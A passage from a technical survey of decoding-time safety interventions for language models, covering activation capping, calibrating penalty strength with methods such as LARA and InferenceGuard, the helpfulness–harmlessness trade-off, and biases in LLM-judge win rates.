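Activation capping intervenes during generation but leaves most activations unchanged. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer both as themselves and as 275 characters, such as an editor and a ghost. They subtracted the average activation of the role-playing answers from that of the ordinary answers to get a direction they call the assistant axis, which measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual helpful behavior. Models drifted away from the assistant end of the axis in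 conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, and harmful answers became more likely when they did.

The cap sets a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum allowed value of h · v. If τ is 5 and h · v is 6, the min term in the formula is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If h · v is 3, the formula adds 2 × v, which raises h · v to 5. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount.

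Lu and colleagues tried several minimums and ranges of layers. The best minimum was the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded answers, close to the average position of the model's ordinary answers. They applied this minimum at 8 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80. On 1,100 prompts that use role-play to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised it slightly.

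This is the best evidence here that steering during generation need not reduce capability, but the researchers chose the settings using the same prompts and benchmarks they reported, which tends to make results look better than they are. Without capping, the role-play prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a rate of about 26% to 35%. The four benchmarks also do not measure refusals of harmless requests.

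The cap's effect also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed where Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers in 31 languages fall on the English axis. Only the English average was above the English minimum, so the cap would alter the model's normal behaviour in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. An operator serving users in several languages may therefore need to calibrate a separate cap for each.

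## Setting the strength of an intervention

Every intervention described so far has an adjustable strength, such as the weight of a contrast, the number of candidates in best-of-N or the size of a shift in activations. Raising it usually reduces harm or falsehood but makes the model less helpful, and past a certain point, as with Inference-Time Intervention, the loss outweighs the gain. Testing only one strength gives little guidance, because it doesn't show how much better or worse a nearby setting would be.

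### Drawing a trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, an evaluator runs the model on prompts that were not used to build the intervention, at zero strength and at several higher strengths, and measures helpfulness and harm at each one. Everything else, including the temperature and the length limit, stays fixed. Each strength gives one point on a plot of helpfulness against harm. The evaluator then discards every setting that does worse on both measures than another setting of the same method. The remaining points form the curve, also known as a Pareto front.

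The table gives invented results for two methods. "Helpful" is the win rate against the unmodified model, and "harmful" is the share of answers that are harmful.

| Strength | Method X, helpful (%) | Method X, harmful (%) | Method Y, helpful (%) | Method Y, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 20 | 57 | 18 |
| Medium | 54 | 12 | 50 | 8 |
| High | 43 | 13 | 42 | 4 |

X at high strength can be excluded because X at medium strength is both more helpful and less harmful. The remaining settings illustrate why testing each method at only one strength cannot show which method is better. Comparing X at medium strength with Y at high strength would show that X is 12 points more helpful. Comparing X at low strength with Y at medium strength would show that Y's rate of harmful answers is 12 points lower. Both results would be correct, but neither would separate the quality of the method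 from the effect of the chosen strength.

A fair comparison holds one measure equal. At 12% harmful answers, X has a win rate of 54%. Y has no setting at 12%, but an operator can reach that level by sending 40% of prompts at random to the low setting and 60% to the medium one. This mixture has a win rate of 0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 50 = 52.8%, so X is slightly ahead. If the operator can accept at most 8% harmful answers, no tested strength of X meets that limit, and Y is the only choice. The better method can therefore depend on how many harmful answers the operator can accept.

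Confirming the lead of 1.2 points would also take far more data than most studies collect. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 points for a win rate near 50% and about 3 points for a harm rate of 12%. Choosing the best of many settings adds a bias, because the best score is partly due to luck. The evaluator should pick the setting on one set of prompts and report its results on another.

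Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, compared whole curves in this way. For each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, they wrote one prompt that elicits high-reward answers and one that elicits low-reward answers, and contrasted the next-token probabilities under the two. They traced a curve for the small model Phi-2 by varying the weights on the objectives. When they combined only the high-reward prompts, the entire curve moved inwards. No choice of weights made up for the missing contrast, which is good evidence that the contrast itself helped, at least according to the reward models that scored the answers.

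### A penalty or a limit

The curve leaves a range of reasonable settings, and someone still has to pick one. For methods that score answers, the simplest way is to set a penalty by hand:

score = reward − λ × cost

The reward model measures helpfulness, the cost model measures harm, and λ is the amount of reward that one unit of harm cancels out. (In controlled decoding, λ stood for the overall strength of the intervention.) The right λ depends on the scales of the two models' scores, so a value that worked for one pair of models is little help in choosing λ for another. For example, if a new cost model gave every answer twice the old score, the right λ would be half as large.

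The alternative is to set a limit on harm and calculate the λ that meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called LARA. It has the same goal as the training method Safe-RLHF, which is to maximise reward while keeping average harm below a limit, but it leaves the model's weights fixed.

### Deriving LARA

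As before, p is the original model's distribution over answers, q is the distribution after the intervention, and β sets the penalty for drifting from p. LARA looks for the q that maximises

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p), subject to average cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and the averages run over prompts as well as answers. The standard way to handle such a limit is to move it into the objective. For any λ of zero or more, add λ × (τ − average cost), which gives

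average of (reward − λ × cost) − β × KL(q ‖ p) + λτ

If q respects the limit, the added term is zero or positive. The maximum of the new expression over all q, written g(λ), is therefore at least as high as any value achievable within the limit. Each λ gives an upper bound, and the lowest of these bounds is the most informative.

For a fixed λ, this is the objective from the discussion of reward models, with reward − λ × cost in place of the reward. Its solution has the same form:

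q(y) = p(y) × exp([reward − λ × cost] / β) ÷ Z

and g(λ) is β times the average of ln Z, plus λτ. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

slope of g = τ − average cost under q

Differentiating g again gives the variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so the slope of g never decreases. The average cost therefore never rises as λ increases.

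The slope of g is zero at its lowest point, so the average cost there equals the limit. The added term is then zero, so q reaches the upper bound while staying within the limit, and no other distribution within the limit can do better. If the average cost is already below the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. If no distribution the model can produce has an average cost below the limit, the problem has no solution.

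Because the average cost never rises as λ increases, binary search finds λ quickly. The operator tries the midpoint of an interval, moves to the upper half if the average cost is above the limit or the lower half if it is below, and repeats.

Raising λ also never makes best-of-N pick a more harmful answer from a fixed set of candidates. Suppose it picks answer 1 at some λ and answer 2 at a larger λ′. Then answer 1 scores at least as high as answer 2 at λ, and answer 2 scores at least as high as answer 1 at λ′. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ) × (cost 1 − cost 2) ≥ 0. Since λ′ is larger than λ, answer 2 cannot be more harmful than answer 1.

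### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how to open a car without the key. Answer A, which explains in detail how to defeat the lock, has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. Answer B, which recommends roadside assistance and explains what proof of ownership to bring, has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. Answer C, which declines to help, has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. In the last two columns, β = 1 and the original model is assumed to give each answer the same probability.

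| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best-of-N picks | Average reward under q | Average cost under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | A | 2.60 | 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 | B | 2.09 | 0.55 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | C | 1.10 | −0.57 |

Suppose the limit on average cost is 0 and the search covers values of λ from 0 to 2. At λ = 1 the average cost is 0.07, slightly too high, so the right λ lies between 1 and 2. At λ = 1.5 the average cost is −0.34, below the limit, so the right λ lies between 1 and 1.5. Repeatedly halving the range in this way converges to λ = 1.06.

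At that value best-of-N picks B, but it would also pick B at any λ between 0.5 and 1.5. Best-of-N always takes the top answer, while q spreads probability over all three, so a λ that just meets the limit for q may be larger than necessary for best-of-N. At λ = 2.0 the penalty is too large, and best-of-N picks the refusal even though B is already within the limit, because the cost model gives a refusal an even lower cost than a safe and useful answer.

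### Calibration in practice

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm. They drew 20 answers per prompt, scored each once, and reused the scores at every step of the search. To guard against differences between these prompts and later ones, they re-estimated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the estimates.

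The next table shows what happened to best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B as they tightened the limit. Lower costs are safer.

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Best-of-20 met every feasible limit, usually with a small margin. At a limit of −3.50 it needed no penalty, since it averaged −3.503 with λ = 0.

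The calibrated λ also measures how much reward, after the KL penalty, the optimal q loses for each unit by which the limit gets stricter. At a limit of −4.00, tightening by 0.1 lowers this reward by about 0.06. At −4.50, the same step lowers it by 1.7 or more, because the model rarely writes anything safer. A sudden jump in λ is therefore a sign that selection has nearly exhausted the model's safe answers and that a stricter limit needs a different model or further training.

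The limit is still a matter of judgement. Chittepu and colleagues set it to −4 for Llama, whose fine-tuned starting model already had low costs, and to 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which needed a higher limit. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. Neither limit translates directly into a share of harmful answers, so an operator would have to read a sample of answers with costs near the limit to know what it permits.

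LARA's estimate of λ provably approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the proven error bound is too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 2, β equal to 1, and 20 answers per prompt, one term in the bound on the error in average cost exceeds 18,000, although the true error cannot exceed 2. The evidence for LARA's calibration comes instead from the table above and similar checks on the Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B.

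Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, offer a limit on average harm with a much tighter guarantee, for a simpler task. A primary model scores a fixed list of candidate answers for helpfulness. If one answer leads all others by more than a set margin, the system returns it. Otherwise a more cautious guardian, which can be a model or a person, picks among the answers within the margin. The guardian's loss on a prompt is how much worse the safest answer within the margin is than the safest answer overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n calibration prompts, the method takes the smallest margin for which

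n / (n + 1) × average loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The expected loss on a new prompt then stays within the limit if the prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts. With 500 calibration prompts and a limit of 0.10, the guarantee requires a measured loss of at most 0.098, which is only slightly below the limit.

In tests with GPT-4.1 as the primary model, the method met every limit from 0.1 to 0.6 and did better than randomly alternating between the primary model and the guardian. But the guardian relied on human severity labels, which no deployed system would have, and each choice was between two existing answers. Neither this method nor *Safety Game* needs access to logits or weights. *Safety Game* treats the choice between a safe but uninformative answer and a helpful but risky one as a zero-sum game and uses linear programming to find the balance.

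### How LARA compared with other methods

Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on Alpaca's instruction data, which gave them starting models with little safety training. They then compared decoding-time methods with training methods on Llama, using 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. The decoding-time methods were best-of-20 and several that steer token by token, including ARGS and CD-Q (the controlled-decoding scorer). They ran each of these with no penalty, with the calibrated λ, and with a larger λ. The training methods were Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers.

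Separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models scored the answers. By these scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Without the penalty, its answers were highly harmful, and with the larger penalty they were less helpful and only slightly safer than with the calibrated λ. The token-level methods were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful. Safe-RLHF did best overall, which is a reason to retrain the model when that is possible.

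For the token-level methods, the team varied λ but kept the overall weight of the score at 2, and ARGS is known to need a weight that suits the reward model and the task. Testing a full range of both values might have changed these methods' curves. The poor result for ARGS is still unsurprising, since it scores unfinished text with a model trained on finished answers. CD-Q, which predicts the final score, did better.

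LARA's derivation also applies only to whole answers. For token-level methods, the calibrated λ is a reasonable starting value, but it does not guarantee that the average cost will meet the limit.

### Limiting every answer instead of the average

A limit on average harm can allow rare but very harmful answers. If 99 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of 0. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on each answer instead. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a harm budget of 10 and subtracts harm scores from it as the model writes. An answer that exceeds its budget gets a large fixed penalty, however useful it is.

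In the theory, the penalty for exceeding the budget goes to infinity, so any way of generating text that has even a tiny probability of exceeding it has an infinite expected penalty. If some way of generating text has a finite expected penalty, the best one must too, so it exceeds the budget with probability zero. This argument assumes that the model can always find an answer within the budget and that the search finds the best solution. "Safe" means only that the cost model's total stays within the budget, so the guarantee can be no more reliable than the cost model.

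The practical version approximates the solution by search. It samples many 32-token continuations, ranks last those that seem likely to exceed the budget, and extends the best quarter. A small trained network, the critic, predicts from the model's activations whether an unfinished answer will end within budget. If every continuation fails, the method tries once more while avoiding the tokens that failed, then continues with whatever it has.

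Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver-v3-7B. They compared it with other methods, including beam search, which also keeps the best of many partial answers. Beam search used either a penalty of λ = 5 or the same budget rule as InferenceGuard.

| Model | Method | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget (%) | Seconds per answer |
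|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Ordinary | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Best-of-500, λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2 | 145 |
| Alpaca | Beam search (256), λ = 5 | 6.69 | −1.28 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Alpaca | Beam search (256), budget | 8.69 | 0.55 | 61.8 | 82 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0 | 71 |
| Beaver | Ordinary | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Beaver | Beam search (128), λ = 5 | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4 | 64 |
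| Beaver | Beam search (128), budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4 | 39 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100 | 39 |

On Alpaca, beam search with a penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard, yet 48% of its answers broke the budget, compared with 9% for InferenceGuard. Beaver shows the same pattern. Lowering the average and keeping each answer within bounds are different goals, and a method tuned for one can do poorly on the other. (The average cost seems to be on a different scale from the budget, since 70% of ordinary Alpaca answers overspent a budget of 10 while the average was only 1.33.)

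The 9% on Alpaca also shows how far the practical search is from the theorem. On Beaver, the search left no violations, but the model's safety training had already brought 76% of ordinary answers within the budget. The same cost model guided the search and counted the violations, so the 100% shows only that every answer was within the budget by that model's scoring. An independent judge might still find some of the answers harmful.

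The table also does not show that budgets always beat penalties, because the penalised methods mostly ran at a single value, λ = 5. However, doubling λ for best-of-500 on Alpaca raised the share within budget by only 2 points and lowered the reward from 6.04 to 5.51, which suggests that a larger λ would not have closed the gap. The Alpaca results do not settle whether InferenceGuard or beam search with a budget is better, because one is safer and the other has the higher reward.

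### Whether helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict

All these methods assume that making a model safer makes it less helpful. The size of this loss depends heavily on how it is measured. Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the Llama answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The ranking of methods was broadly similar, but the ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ, even though the cost model had measured a fall in harm.

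To explain this, the team correlated the helpfulness and harmlessness scores across all methods and values of λ. The correlation was 0.73 for scores from GPT-4o-mini, the LLM judge, and 0.13 for scores from the separate reward and cost models. They think both of GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect the overall quality of an answer, so when a larger λ makes answers safer but less helpful, the two changes cancel out. They therefore recommend the separate models for measuring the trade-off.

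The opposite reading is that the separate models exaggerate the trade-off, and that safer answers are often better in other ways too. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* supports this reading. Its reward models trained only on harmlessness ranked the right response higher for 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, but for only 5.8% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Such a model gives low scores to good answers to innocent questions, so its scores show a conflict where none exists. However, these were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and their training data differed from that of the graders in the LARA study, so those graders may not have the same fault to the same degree.

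The two correlations don't show which reading is right. They depend on which answers went into the pool, and this pool contained many settings chosen to trade reward against cost. The LLM judge could also have given incoherent answers from the weaker methods low marks for everything, which would raise its correlation. A better test would have people rate the same answers for both qualities. Until then, an operator should treat a fall in harm that appears only in the cost model's scores as unconfirmed.

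Fu and colleagues found a negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in Phi-2's answers to prompts from two preference datasets. They scored each answer with a separate reward model for each quality, and the rank correlation was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF. These results rely on reward-model scores for one small model and pool answers to different prompts. A compliant answer to a dangerous request scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, and enough such answers can produce a negative correlation even if, for most prompts, the more helpful answer is also the safer one. They also found that their contrastive method could raise helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together.

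Part of the conflict also appears in human-labelled data. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) analyses prompts and responses that people had labelled for the severity of sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. Responses that increased the harm by complying remained highly relevant to the request, while the safe responses included generic refusals of little relevance. This trade-off does not depend on a reward model's scores, but it partly reflects the models' use of refusals, which are only one way to avoid harm.

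Training experiments disagree on whether better methods can avoid the loss in helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested several ways of training models that carry out tasks with tools, and found that gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. The relationship was nearly linear, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation. Training for both at once produced the same pattern. The paper leaves open whether the cause was the training algorithm, too little data or a deeper conflict between the two goals.

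In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI replaced training that teaches a model to either comply or refuse with training that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. In a controlled comparison, safety stayed the same or improved, and the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a 1-to-4 scale. Gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small. Much of the earlier loss of helpfulness on malicious prompts therefore came from refusing outright, a tendency that decoding-time methods can also strengthen.

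Direct conflicts may also be fairly rare. To test Conformal Arbitrage on hard cases, Overman and Bayati searched about 90,000 pairs of answers in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset for those in which the two answers differed in severity of harm and the more helpful one was more harmful. They found 3,552, or about 4%. The rate could be much higher among dangerous requests, because pairs of equally safe answers cannot meet the condition. A trade-off curve drawn only from hard cases will overstate how much helpfulness is lost for safety in ordinary use, so an operator should also draw one from prompts like those expected in use.

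## Measuring helpfulness with pairwise win rates

Helpfulness at each point on a trade-off curve is usually measured by the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the modified model's answer to another system's. The win rate is simple to compute but easy to misread, because the choice of comparison system, judge and scoring rule can change it by more than the intervention does.

### From two answers to a percentage

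Both systems answer the same fixed set of prompts, none of which were used to build the intervention, with the same token limit and other settings. An LLM judge reads each prompt and the two answers, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes a simple rule for combining the two verdicts, which is to keep the verdict if they agree and otherwise count the comparison as a tie.

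Suppose there are no ties and the modified model wins 55% of comparisons on 805 prompts. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 805) = 0.034

or 3.4 points, so the interval runs from 51.6% to 58.4%. The two verdicts on a prompt concern the same pair of answers, so they count as one observation. Treating them as 1,610 separate ones would shrink the margin to a misleading 2.4 points. Confirming a lead of only 2 points would take about 2,400 prompts.

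The interval covers only random variation from the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, not the judge's mistakes. Random mistakes pull the result towards 50%. For example, a judge that picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time turns a true win rate of 60% into 56%. Mistakes that consistently favour one system can push the result in either direction, and adding prompts does not remove them.

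### Ties and net win rates

Papers treat ties in different ways. Suppose the modified model wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 30%.

| Reported figure | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 40 | 40 |
| Ties count as half a win | 40 + 15 | 55 |
| Ties left out | 40 / 70 | 57 |
| Wins and ties together | 40 + 30 | 70 |
| Net win rate | 40 − 30 | 10 |

Counting ties as half a win, as Balashankar and colleagues do, has the advantage that 50% always means the two systems are level. For the net win rate, the level point is 0%. The net win rate is twice the half-tie win rate minus 100%, so its margin of error is also twice as large. With these ties and 805 prompts, the margin is 2.9 points for the half-tie win rate and 5.7 for the net win rate. Readers may mistake a net win rate of 10% for an ordinary win rate, which would mean the model lost badly, or for a 10% improvement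 in quality, although it measures how often the judge preferred an answer and not by how much.

### The choice of opponent

The most direct comparison is with the same model without the intervention, which isolates what the intervention changed. The alternative is a fixed reference model, which allows comparisons between papers. AlpacaEval, for example, compares every system with GPT-4 Turbo on the same 805 instructions.

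Measuring win rate against a fixed opponent can hide a real improvement if the opponent is much stronger than the model under test. Suppose a small model beats the opponent on 3% of prompts, and an intervention makes it beat its unmodified self 55% of the time. If both results reflect a single scale of quality, its win rate against the opponent rises only to about 3.6%. On 805 prompts, that is about five extra wins, too few to distinguish from chance.

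The assumption of a single scale also fails when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports such cycles in AlpacaEval and finds that the ranking of models depends heavily on which one serves as the fixed opponent. To measure an intervention's effect, evaluators should therefore directly compare the model with and without it, and use a fixed reference only as a supplement.

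### The order of the answers

Judges sometimes choose an answer because of its position. Suppose two systems are equally good, but position decides 30% of verdicts in favour of the first answer. The system that always comes first will win 65% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders turns the position-driven verdicts into ties and brings the win rate back to 50%.

The size of this bias varies greatly between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order in 1,120 pairs of answers. Verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

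The direction of position bias can change even for a single judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders for 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its verdict.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found one reason for such reversals. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian at equal length, and had four judges compare the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the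 second for 1%. With the article at the bottom, those figures were 7% and 26%. Because position bias can change with the prompt layout, an evaluator needs to run each comparison in both orders rather than measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from later results.

Some studies find little position bias. Soumik tested five larger judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found almost none. But the two answers in that test were identical and the judge could declare a tie, so it didn't have to choose between them. The summaries in the Guardian study were different texts of similar quality, which is closer to comparing a model with a slightly modified version of itself. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, and each position received between 17.9% and 22.4% of first places, against an expected 20%.

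Zarei and colleagues found that adding only an "Equal" option to the simple prompt increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, often because a judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When the judge considered one criterion at a time, adding both a written analysis before the choice and an "Equal" option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%.

With the improvement, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and more than half of the comparisons were ties in both orders. The study had no human ratings to check whether those ties were correct. At those rates, a judge would pick the same winner in both orders for roughly 70 to 235 of 805 prompts.

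### Length, formatting and familiar text

An intervention can win comparisons by changing how an answer looks. Decoding-time methods are at risk of this because steering often makes answers more elaborate or more terse, as Ong and colleagues found.

To separate appearance from content, Soumik built pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, the same content appeared as markdown (with headings, bullets or bold text) and as plain prose. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other. Zero means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer.

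| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges have a large formatting bias, which human preference doesn't fully explain. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The length figures come from only 50 pairs, so the smaller ones could be due to chance. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A longer answer can deserve to win because it is more complete, so an evaluator cannot treat every such win as a mistake.

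Other measurements of length bias range from strong to slight. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. After Zarei and colleagues made the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the longer summary won 57%. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons implied by the rankings.

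Judges may also favour their own answers and, more generally, text they find easy to predict, as they did in earlier studies summarised by *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026). A decoding-time intervention changes which tokens a model chooses, so it can change how predictable answers are to the judge without changing their quality. Using a judge from a different model family than the model under test reduces part of this risk.

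Another reason to use two judges is that judges often disagree on individual pairs. In the Guardian study, the four judges ranked the summarising models similarly, but their agreement on individual pairs was only 0.29 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges also sometimes disagree with people. Soumik's best combination of judge and procedure matched human labels on 71% of 400 comparisons. In the LARA study, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and safety ratings were highly correlated, which suggests that asking a judge to rate the two separately does not guarantee independent scores.

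### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's first version randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for their length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its answers to the ordinary prompt. The win rate was 22.9% for concise answers and 64.3% for detailed ones.

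Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of preferring the model = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function is another name for the sigmoid. The model term measures how good the model is in general compared with the opponent, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

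φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how much length matters for this model. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the first. After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability for every instruction and takes the average.

For example, suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.41), or 60%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the model looked better than its opponent only because its answer was longer.

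| Model and metric | Concise (%) | Standard (%) | Detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and less of it for Claude 2.1. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate can still be gamed somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved it between 23% and 29% for one Llama-3-8B model by asking for shorter or longer answers.

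The length correction may understate how much a safety intervention reduces helpfulness. If the intervention makes a model refuse some harmless requests in a single sentence, those answers lose, but the regression may attribute part of the loss to their length and remove it from the score. Dubois and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact the best ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. An evaluator should therefore report both win rates and the average answer length, and count refusals separately.

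### How SDA works

The results for SDA ("steering-driven distribution alignment") show how much these choices matter. In *SDA*, Xia and Deng (2026) tested the method on eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and reported average improvements of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. These figures are net win rates (wins minus losses) against the unmodified models. If there were no ties, SDA won 82.2% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 17.8%, and it won 65% of the honesty comparisons and 55.8% of the harmlessness comparisons.

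The method is a contrast between two prompts for one model. The operator writes an alignment instruction, such as a request to be truthful and avoid speculation. At each step, the model calculates next-token probabilities with the instruction and without it, and SDA amplifies the difference:

score(token) = log p_with + k × a × [log p_with − log p_without]

Here k is a fixed strength, which Xia and Deng set to 2, and a depends on the question. To find a, the unmodified model first writes a complete answer, and GPT-4.1 gives it a score S of up to 100. Then

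a = 2 × [1 / (1 + exp(1 − 100 / S)) − 0.5]

A perfect score of 100 gives a = 0, a score of 50 gives 0.46 and a score of 20 gives 0.96, so worse answers lead to stronger amplification. Even when a is zero, the instruction stays in the prompt.

SDA also lowers the sampling temperature when the instruction changes the probabilities. The temperature starts at 0.6 and halves for every 0.01 of Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, down to a minimum of 0.2. A divergence of 0.016 is enough to reach that minimum, and the largest possible divergence is 0.69. The unmodified model always samples at 0.6.

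### SDA's results by model

GPT-4.1 scored both answers from 0 to 100, and scores within one point of each other counted as a tie. The table shows SDA's net win rates over the unmodified models on all prompts. "Empathy" covers messages about emotional situations, and "summaries" covers summarising dialogues. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA contain harmful requests.

| Model | Empathy | Summaries | Truthful, TruthfulQA | Helpful, BeaverTails | Helpful, HarmfulQA | Harmless, BeaverTails | Harmless, HarmfulQA |
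|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.2 | 23.4 | 27.6 | 44.7 | 53.9 | 13.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 87.1 | 41.1 | 52.7 | 45.6 | 54.8 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 97.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.0 | 56.7 | 8.1 | −1.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.1 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 24.5 | 8.1 | −8.6 |
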